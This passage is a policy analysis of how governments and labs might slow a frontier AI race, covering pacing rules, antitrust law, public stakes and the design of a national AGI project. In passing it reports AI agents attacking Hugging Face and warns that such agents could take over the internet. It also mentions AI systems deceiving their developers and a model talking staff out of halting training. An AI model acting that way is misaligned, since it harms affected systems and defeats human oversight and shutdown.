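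The pledge on military decisions comes from Bessent's interview, but the Xinhua wording that Rediff quotes does not mention it. By late November, neither side had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so the two countries were still competing over the main input to AI while they held talks.

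These meetings are a modest start towards resolving a trust dilemma. Each government has told the other that it worries about losing control of AI, which could make restraint more believable. But neither has promised to slow down, and there is no agreed limit on development for either to check.

### A project that includes the rivals

Another approach is to give foreign governments a share in the project, as the philosopher William MacAskill proposes in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. His model is Intelsat, which the United States and other countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

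The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would pay for much larger training runs. Other countries, including China, could join later.

Members would ban frontier training outside the project. MacAskill's draft treaty requires permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. That limit could change. If training compute has continued to grow at its earlier rate, the largest private runs already use about five times that much.

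The United States would hold 52% of the shares and could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The other founders would hold 15%, so all nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision if every share carried a vote. Half of the project's compute would be outside the United States. Every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres and would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights. MacAskill concedes that the United States might reject the shared switches. His alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy them if others broke the agreement.

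The proposal is meant to give outsiders a reason not to race. Countries that stay out could receive a share of the profits and access to some models, and the project would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they could not attack members or train models above the limit without permission. Countries that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade with the project.

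China's share looks small. MacAskill reserves 10% of the shares for countries in good standing and divides half of that equally and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get roughly 1% of the project. It could buy more by joining, but it would still be investing in an organisation where the United States had a majority.

On Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, China would fear an American-controlled monopoly on superintelligence. A promise to respect its sovereignty would do little to reassure China if nobody could enforce it after the project succeeded. The two-thirds rule gives some protection against the United States acting alone, but the other founders are American allies. The proposal would therefore be better at preventing a race among allies than at ending one with China, unless China accepted terms much like those it could expect if it lost the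 race.

MacAskill calls an international project tentatively desirable, though he worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. He has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to work out how to make AI behave as intended.

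## Common rules for all labs without a joint programme

A government could slow the labs by limiting how fast every lab in the country may develop AI, without merging them, funding them or building its own lab. A government programme is worth setting up only if it does better than such a limit. A domestic rule would not bind Chinese labs, but the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may still be good to start with one.

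In Gan's model, a common rule slows the race so much mainly because no lab falls behind by waiting when every lab slows by the same amount. A government might not tolerate the 69 months that the labs' preferred rule would take. Gan also calculates the best rule that delays the finish by no more than a year. Under that rule, each lab puts 7.7% of its compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%.

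The figure in the merger illustration reached 36% only if managers chose to put all the freed compute into safety, whereas a common rule depends on somebody enforcing it.

### Why a common rule needs monitoring

Each lab does best if its rivals obey a common rule but it does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position this way in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

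The following example uses Gan's formulas to estimate how strong the temptation to cheat is, but it is not one of his results. Suppose a rule holds three labs to a research share of 10%, and one secretly goes back to 50%. It finishes about ten months before the others, and its chance of winning rises from 33% to 52%. The probability of catastrophe also rises, from 52% to about 61%, and a catastrophe would harm the cheating lab like everyone else. Even so, its expected payoff is about 5% higher than if it had obeyed.

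Amodei proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that promises about pace can be checked. The evaluators would report incidents and examine models during and after training. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI later did the same. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that neither has given evaluators everything it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

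Each rule requires evaluators to check different things. To enforce Gan's limit on the research share, they would have to see what a lab's chips were doing and distinguish capability research from safety research. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project favour a similar limit, on the compute that labs use for AI research. Amodei would instead block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Someone would then have to judge how much safety is enough, and Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputes about this while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

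Amodei also wants a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a much more capable model to help build later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are highly uncertain median estimates, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A waiting period might be easier to check than a research share, since evaluators would be looking for one forbidden use of one model.

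### One lab slowing down alone

A lab can slow down by itself without waiting for a law. Gan calculates the effect when one of three labs limits its research share and the other two choose their best response. The starting point is again a 50% research share and a 75% probability of catastrophe.

| Restrained research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one lab restrained | Catastrophe probability, all three restrained | Share of the common rule's benefit |
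|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

All three labs would choose the 0.06% share if they decided together. Even when one lab adopts it alone, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. Most of the benefit comes from the careful lab's own restraint, since by Gan's formulas the probability would be about 61% if the rivals had not slowed at all. The careful lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning would drop from a third to about 1%, which few companies could justify to their investors.

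Anthropic's delay in training its next model is a far smaller sacrifice. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would start pretraining the model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei said Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

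His September essay gives his wider reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He still opposes stopping development altogether because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes companies can build it safely.

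Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland himself thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept this up through the whole period of rapid progress, it would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

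This promise is as hard for outsiders to check as the delay itself. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The delay was not entirely new either, because the company's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect its models from theft.

Rivals probably won't respond to such a small delay. In Gan's main case, two labs do not change their pace when the third slows slightly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier voluntary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

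The delay may still be useful as an example. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have punished it for waiting. This is weak evidence because MSCI added the company to its global indexes the same day, so index funds had to buy the shares.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more labs but does not limit their pace. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of the five main American labs and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

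- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

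The companies also agreed to stop their models from hacking into systems and to meet regularly to set safety standards. But they did not agree on a single auditor or testing method, as Business Standard notes, so two companies could pass very different audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether Congress should later turn it into law.

Gan argues that the accord leaves the race as it was. Each lab can still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from getting ahead. Audits might lead labs to do more safety research, but raising every lab's safety share to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe only to 53.6%, because the labs speed up. By his formulas, the probability would be about 46% if they kept their old pace. With the same safety share under a common rule, it would be 4.1%.

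Audits could also make safety research more productive, but labs would again use part of the gain to go faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their old pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the probability would fall only to 66%.

A drop from 75% to 53.6% would still be worthwhile, and it is slightly more than one lab could achieve by almost stopping its capability research. Gan probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up, because in his 25% case they put all their remaining compute into research and serve no customers. A bigger problem is that the accord doesn't require labs to devote 25% of their compute, or any other share, to safety.

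Gan's model leaves out some of the benefits of audits. An auditor who finds that an AI system is deceiving its developers can prevent harm even if the lab's safety spending stays the same, but the model doesn't include such discoveries. The labs in his model also choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot slow down after a bad audit. On the other hand, the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so a lab that did badly might face little outside pressure to change. If Congress made all four layers compulsory, the audits would be harder to avoid, but each lab would still decide how fast to develop AI.

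### Why agreements on pace carry more legal risk

The companies would risk breaking American antitrust law if they used their regular meetings to agree on a pace of development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. But they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to limit output.

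In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that a joint pause looks much like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. The Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public, treating the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI labs, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the labs.

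Shared safety research is much easier to defend under antitrust law because each lab still decides what to build and when to sell it. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of an attack. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, but one that leaves open whether labs may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it.

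The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model, and other labs pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. A formal agreement among the labs is the riskiest design. If each lab instead signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who can trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still holds back other labs' products.

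Felstead argues that a pause would work only if labs made commitments, notified one another, checked compliance and punished cheating, but that doing so would prove an agreement existed. The legal risk is lowest when each lab decides for itself whether to pause, but that is close to one lab holding back alone, which achieves little in Gan's model.

Some lawyers think pacing is in less danger. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the labs made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures and let releases come later as a result.

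Joint safety work can also go wrong. European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A shared AI safety standard could do similar harm if labs agreed never to exceed it.

A September 2026 lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, of illegally coordinating a slowdown at the expense of their paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused. Even a lab that expected to win might prefer to avoid years in court.

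### What existing law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the main American law that protects joint research. Congress passed it in 1984 and later extended it to joint production and standard-setting. Courts must judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason. Members that notify the government of their venture also pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust case, rather than triple damages.

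A joint safety laboratory could fit this law well, but an agreement on the pace of AI development could not easily fit it. The Act generally does not cover agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, unless the restriction protects confidential information. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, concludes that existing protections of this kind are partial, and that companies may need help from the government or a new law.

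So a consortium like SEMATECH, which did not restrict what its members did in their own laboratories, has a clearer legal basis than an agreement that would directly slow the race.

### Guidance, exemption or obligation

In September Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. OpenAI's chief lobbyist had already said the company did not need a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. That is consistent with the law, which distinguishes talking about safety from agreeing on speed.

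The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. Their concern is reasonable because labs allowed to agree on research limits would also have a chance to agree on prices or shut out a newcomer. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

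The least drastic change would be clearer guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors until 2024, and have since opened an inquiry into new ones. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggests the agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. A company can also describe its plans to the Justice Department in advance and ask whether the department would object. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, has said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting.

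The government could go further and convene the labs itself. Officials at the meetings could stop a discussion of safety from turning into one about prices, and federal agencies would be unlikely to sue over a plan they had helped to arrange. But state attorneys general and customers could still sue. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about petrol prices, that federal officials' approval gave oil companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it.

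An exemption passed by Congress could protect the labs from those suits too, but only labs that wanted to slow down would use it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded to the call for a slowdown without endorsing it. If Meta stayed out, it would be like the unrestrained rivals in Gan's table, who slow a little and take most of the others' chance of winning.

A law that requires every lab to slow down would largely remove the antitrust problem because, as Felstead writes, obeying a legal obligation is plainly not a conspiracy. Reluctant labs would also have to comply. Congress or a regulator would set the pace, so the companies would have less opportunity to design the rule for their own benefit. Felstead thinks such a law is the cleanest solution but sees no sign that one is coming soon.

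Until Congress acts, antitrust law gives a merger an advantage over cooperation, because the managers of a single national project could slow all its work without an agreement between competitors. The merger itself would still need approval or its own law.

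## Design choices that decide whether racing falls or grows

A programme's effect on the race depends on decisions the government makes when setting it up. Those decisions can lead a merged project to hurry or separate labs to go slowly, so the legal form alone does not determine the outcome.

### Who may train models outside the programme

A national project that leaves private labs free to train frontier models becomes another competitor in the race. Exclusivity reduces the number of rivals, and even one weak rival matters. In Gan's formula, the racing hurdle is 0.25% a month for a project with no rivals and 5.0% for a project with one equally advanced rival. Extending the formula to an uneven race gives about 3.5% if the rival is one year behind and 2.0% if it is two years behind. A government that exempted a lab because it looked too weak to win could therefore bring back a good part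 of the pressure to race.

The government could keep labs outside the project from training frontier models by licensing large training runs or controlling the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act gives the president some power over how suppliers distribute goods and services needed for national defence. If the project took most of the available compute, these labs could not train frontier models, even without a formal ban or nationalisation. She adds that using the Act this way is open to dispute, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

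One proposal would reserve only the most expensive stage, frontier pretraining, for a single public project. Only that project could increase the effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) used in pretraining. It would also test the resulting models for catastrophic risks and do any further training needed for those tests and its own research. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access to them.

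This would end duplicated pretraining and the domestic contest to have the best base model. The public could still choose among several sellers. The project could not charge monopoly prices or spend large profits on lobbying, because the law would bar it from every other activity.

The boundary between the project and the companies is the weak point. Labs now make much of their progress in mathematics and coding after pretraining, by having a model practise on problems and rewarding it for correct answers. If companies could do this kind of training without limit, they might race on that instead, so the law would probably have to cap it too. The project would also have its own AI agents for research, which might be more capable than anything the companies could sell. Nobody has yet shown that a government could reliably limit the power of such a project.

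### How much goes to the winner

A programme can also leave the number of labs alone and change what they gain by coming first. Gan varies the prize while keeping three labs and the same advantage from a head start:

| Prize, compared with what each lab is worth anyway | Prize share | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 4.5 | 8.4% | 49% |
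| Three times as large | 0.50 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Nine times as large | 0.75 | 12.0 | 95% | 81% |

Lowering the prize share from 0.50 to 0.25 cuts the risk by 26 percentage points. Raising it to 0.75 adds only six points, because the labs run out of compute to move into research. If labs already race as fast as Gan assumes, shrinking the prize would therefore change the risk more than enlarging it would. If they are slower today, a large new prize would raise the risk by more than six points.

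Making a head start half as valuable would have the same effect as halving the prize share. A government could, for example, sign short contracts so that a lab that comes second this year can win the work next year. South Korea's contest makes a head start more valuable, because a team that falls behind at the wrong moment loses its chips.

However, governments control only part of the prize, because most of it comes from private customers and investors. To share the private part, a government would need a tax or a contract that moved some of the winner's profits to the other labs, and those labs would have to believe the government could collect. A company with superintelligence might be powerful enough to keep everything, and rivals who expect that have as much reason to race as before.

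### Public stakes in AI companies

Returns can also be shared through ownership, which became a serious subject in Washington in 2026. In early July, OpenAI was discussing giving the government 5% of its shares and wanted other American AI companies to do the same. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, valued the OpenAI stake at $42.6 billion. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. When TIME later asked President Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

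Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced on 18 June, goes much further. The largest AI companies would hand over half their stock, and a seven-member commission would vote the shares. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says that the president would choose the nominees from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. A company such as Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest.

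Common ownership means that the same investors hold large stakes in competing companies. Managers who act for these investors have little reason to take business from a rival, because the investors lose on one holding what they gain on the other. Researchers measure this with a profit weight, which is 0 if a company ignores a rival's profits and 1 if it values them as much as its own, as it would after a merger (Ederer and Tecu, *Common Ownership*, 2025).

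Adding a profit weight, w, to Gan's equations gives a rough idea of what public stakes could do. The hurdle becomes

V = [Nr + κ(N−1)π(1−w)] / [1 + w(N−1)]

When w = 0, this is his racing hurdle, and when w = 1, it falls to r, the hurdle under a common rule. Suppose the government owns the same fraction of three labs, a different investor owns the rest of each, and every owner has influence in proportion to its shares. Stakes of 5% produce a profit weight w of only 0.003 and lower the hurdle from 8.3% a month to 8.2%. Stakes of 50% produce a weight of 0.5 and lower the hurdle to about 2.3%. Gan finds a 33% probability of catastrophe at a hurdle of 2.75%, so half-ownership would bring the probability slightly below 33%.

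The calculation depends on the government using its votes. It paid $8.9 billion for about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 but took no board seat, and a passive stake like that would leave the labs' decisions to their other owners. The government can also influence a company without owning many shares. It has a "golden share" in the steelmaker U.S. Steel that lets it veto decisions such as plant closures, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. A similar veto over training runs could slow the race more than a 5% stake would.

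The government would also have to want a slower pace, even though its stakes would gain value as the industry grew. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company. That stake would be worth $60 billion and would give the government a financial reason to help the company expand. An administration that worried little about the danger could use its shares to make all the labs go faster.

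Evidence from other industries is mixed. The best-known study, which Ederer and Tecu review, found higher US air fares on routes where the airlines had more owners in common. Critics object that its measure of common ownership includes market shares, which depend on prices. A later study used a method that partly avoids this problem and reached similar results, but other studies have found little or no effect.

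Research on innovation bears more directly on racing. In *Innovation*, Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024) compared listed American companies by how similar their technologies were and how much their products competed. Common ownership was associated with less innovation when companies mainly took customers from each other, and with more when they mainly learned from each other's research. Each pattern applied to about half the companies. The researchers also studied BlackRock's purchase of another large asset manager, which changed who owned the companies for reasons unrelated to innovation. They found limited evidence that common ownership increases patenting among technologically similar companies, and no robust evidence that it lowers innovation among competitors.

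Frontier labs use similar technology and sell to the same customers, so both effects would apply to them. A common owner might discourage labs from rushing to beat each other but also encourage general research that would help them all. Gan's equations leave out the second effect, so the drop to 2.3% is probably too optimistic.

A government that owns labs also has conflicting jobs. In a post that Leddy quotes, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute warns that the state buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, so it cannot stay neutral once it owns part of them. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* asks who would get a Pentagon contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. If a lab with public shareholders got easier safety reviews, its competitors would have to move faster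 to keep up.

Antitrust law is another complication. In 2025 the American antitrust agencies said that the protections for passive investors do not cover investors who use stakes in competing companies to push for industry-wide cuts in output. That statement concerned private funds and coal, but a public fund that told every lab to slow down would be doing something similar, and it would need clear authority from Congress. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), even the 5% plan would probably need such authority.

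### Who sees the results, and when

The faster a lab's findings spread, the less it gains by making them first. Gan works out the extreme case, where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then advance together, so none can improve its chance of winning by speeding up. One lab's research also raises the danger at every lab, in the same proportion as it brings forward everyone's finish. Each lab therefore weighs the full danger against the benefit of finishing sooner, and the labs settle on the same pace as they would under a common rule.

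At that pace, an average of only 0.06% of compute goes to capability research. If the labs kept their findings private but being first brought no advantage, they would devote 0.33% to it. The share is higher because a lab with private findings still ignores most of the danger it creates for others.

Publication normally speeds a field up, but Gan counts the labs' shared work as the average of their contributions, so three labs that publish advance no faster than one. If sharing also saved them from repeating each other's work, they could go faster, but in his model they would choose to do even less research and keep the same slow pace.

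In practice, publication would fall short of this in ways that Gan acknowledges. Any delay before publication gives the lab that made the discovery a head start. By his formula, a lab six months ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 44% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level, so a rule that allowed six months of secrecy would leave much of the contest in place. Labs could also keep their best work private, and evaluators would struggle to recognise a discovery that nobody had written down.

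Foreign access is probably the largest obstacle. Chinese labs could read anything American labs published, and Gan leaves foreign rivals out of this part of his model. Sharing only among domestic labs would reduce the problem, though the findings would still reach thousands of employees. A consortium that included every frontier lab and shared everything immediately would come close to his ideal case domestically. SEMATECH was far from that, because its members kept their own laboratories and secrets.

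A programme could instead require labs to publish only their safety findings. This would give rivals little direct help in building more capable systems, but it would not reduce the competition between labs. For example, by Gan's figures, doubling the productivity of safety research would bring the probability of catastrophe to 32% if labs kept their old pace. But with the danger lower, labs would move as much compute as possible into capability research, which would raise the probability to 44%. That is still far below 75%, so safety findings are worth sharing.

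### One approval gate for several rivals

Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, funded several rival developers without letting them compete by lowering safety standards. The health and defence departments launched it in May 2020 and aimed to have the first doses ready by January 2021. They backed six vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies, so that the programme could continue if one technology failed.

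The government agreed to buy doses from several companies before anyone knew which vaccines would work. In July 2020 it promised Pfizer and its partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the regulator authorised the vaccine. Moderna received public money for its trials. A company that finished second could still sell many doses, so there was less to gain from finishing first.

All the companies had to satisfy one regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In June 2020 it said a vaccine should be at least 50% effective. In October it asked for a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose before it would authorise emergency use, which ruled out authorisation before the November election. The White House resisted this standard at first, but the FDA published it.

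No company could gain by skipping this step. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson each paused trials that autumn after a participant fell ill, and both stayed in the programme. The FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Much of the time saved came from manufacturing doses during the trials. This put public money at risk if a vaccine failed, but it did not make the trials less strict.

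For AI, a government could likewise promise contracts to every lab that passed a common safety test. This would affect both the size of the prize and the temptation to cut safety work. But the test would have to come earlier than it does for vaccines, because a frontier model could cause harm while its developers are still training it or using it internally, whereas an untested vaccine does no harm in storage. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes checkpoints before and after pretraining, before internal use, and before a model gets new permissions, such as internet access. At each checkpoint, a supermajority of the project's board would have to accept a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe.

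Regulators also know much less about what to measure in AI than in medicine or nuclear power. The FDA could count infections in people who had received the vaccine and people who had not. Nuclear regulators ask reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. AI has no comparable standard, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers cannot yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. If approval required meeting a strict standard, companies would probably wait a long time for it, and they would press the government to lower the standard.

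A gate also does little to slow labs between tests. If the first lab to pass could release its model immediately, labs would race to pass first. The government could weaken that incentive by opening each stage to all labs on the same date, though a careful lab that was ready early would then have to wait for slower ones.

### Speed targets, safety targets and the power to pause

Operation Warp Speed shows that a programme can have a deadline without lowering its safety standard, provided the people responsible for speed do not control approval. Even there, the separation was imperfect because the FDA is part of the health department, which helped run the programme. A national AI project might have no separation. If its leaders' task is to reach AGI before China, every test that delays the project counts against them, so they have a reason to hurry even without a domestic rival.

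Under a safety target, the project could instead start each new stage only if the estimated risk was below a certain level. Managers would have less to gain by finishing a month early. But this works only if the estimate is hard to manipulate, and a government could change the target if it saw a foreign competitor catching up.

A single project does have an advantage in setting such limits, because it would have no domestic competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2025 Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project would have less need for that exception and could apply one threshold for stopping to all frontier work in the country.

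The project would also need to decide who can stop a training run. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme, even junior technical staff could order an immediate halt. One designated colleague would carry out the order and have no contact with the model while on duty, so that the model could not talk them out of it. The person who ordered the halt would have to justify it, perhaps within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff, and the board would ultimately decide whether to resume. Toyota uses the same principle in its factories, where any worker who suspects a fault can stop the production line.

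The president could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis, but could not order the work to resume. That limit matters at least as much as the power to halt, because a political leader worried about losing a race is more likely to want to resume work than to stop it.

If anyone can stop the work, someone could use that power for sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause and requiring other teams to review the request quickly, but that could be too slow in an emergency. Even a broad right to pause will do little if people who use it lose their careers, and staff in a project founded to win a race may reasonably fear that.

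### Limits on the project's own power

Many of the choices that reduce racing also concentrate power. Barnett and Scher rate an American national project as having a low risk of misuse but a high risk of loss of control, war and the permanent lock-in of a harmful regime. They rate today's light regulation as high risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium risk for war and lock-in. On their ratings, a national project would reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risks of war and lock-in.

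Some checks make the project easier to observe from within. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a formal dissent process, modelled on one at the American nuclear regulator, in which a panel of three experts reviews technical objections. A representative could argue the case so that the objector stays anonymous. Existing law might not protect the objector. It covers government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to demonstrate when experts disagree about whether one exists. Nobody has tested whether the law protects people who use dissent channels.

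Keeping other organisations strong would be a surer way to limit the project, but strong organisations can become rivals. To avoid this, the pretraining proposal would keep independent companies in the product market and out of frontier training. This might also help the rules last, because if the project started selling its own products, the companies would lose money and have both the motive and the means to challenge it in court.

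Written rules can still lose their force quickly. According to the Cato Institute, the White House began acquiring stakes in companies one deal at a time after it found that a sovereign wealth fund would need action by Congress. By November 2026 the institute had counted 41 companies with completed or announced federal equity deals, though 22 of the deals had only been announced. An administration that wanted a faster AI project could similarly work around a board, for instance by moving staff and chips to an agency the board did not oversee.

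The project's success could further weaken the checks on it. Legislators would find it harder to cut off an organisation that supplied the army, the intelligence services and much of the economy with AI. Permission that expires unless renewed is therefore probably safer than limits that someone has to enforce. For example, if the project's licence to train expired after each model, the project would stop unless Congress acted.

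### The same budget spent in two ways

Suppose a government has a budget equal to the prize for which three labs, level in the race, already compete. In Gan's main case, that prize is three times what each lab is worth whether or not it wins, so the budget would be far larger than that of any current programme.

In a winner-take-all contest, the whole budget goes to the lab that finishes first. The three rivals remain and the prize doubles, which raises the prize share from 0.50 to 0.67 and the hurdle from 8.3% a month to 10.8%. Labs in Gan's model put the maximum of 95% of their compute into research once the hurdle reaches 10.6%, so they finish in 14.6 months, with an 81% probability of catastrophe. If the money attracted a fourth, equally dangerous lab, the probability would be about 89%.

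In an exclusive joint project, the three labs move all their frontier training into one organisation, and the law forbids such training anywhere else. Each lab's owners receive a third of the budget and of any later profits. No domestic rival remains, and nobody gains by beating anyone else at home.

The project's pace then depends on its managers. Suppose their mandate allows them to finish in 30 months, a year later than the racing labs would have. By Gan's square-root rule, finishing in that time takes 2.6% of the pooled compute. If they also put a quarter of the compute into safety research, his formulas give a probability of catastrophe of about 16%. But if the managers have orders to hurry and keep the old research share of 50%, the project finishes in 12.5 months and the probability of catastrophe is 85%, as in the earlier merger illustration.

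The table also includes the option of keeping the labs separate and giving each a third of the budget, whether or not it wins.

| Use of the budget | Domestic rivals | Prize share | Months taken | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | Three labs | 0.50 | 18 | 75% |
| Everything to the winner | Three labs | 0.67 | 14.6 | 81% |
| A third to each separate lab | Three labs | 0.33 | 25 | 58% |
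| Joint project, cautious managers | None | – | 30 | 16% |
| Joint project, hurried managers | None | – | 12.5 | 85% |

The hurdles, dates and probabilities come from Gan's equations and share their weaknesses, including the starting assumption of a 75% risk. Gan also uses the model to predict how the separate labs respond to the money. That prediction depends mainly on no new lab entering and on the companies caring about the prize in the way he assumes.

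Assessing the joint project requires many more judgements, including assumptions that the ban keeps outsiders from training, that the labs' owners accept the terms, and that China does not speed up in response. The model also does not predict whether managers would be cautious or hurried, a difference that changes the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. On these figures, a government that saw less than about a 40% chance of keeping the managers cautious would do better to pay the three labs equally and leave them separate.
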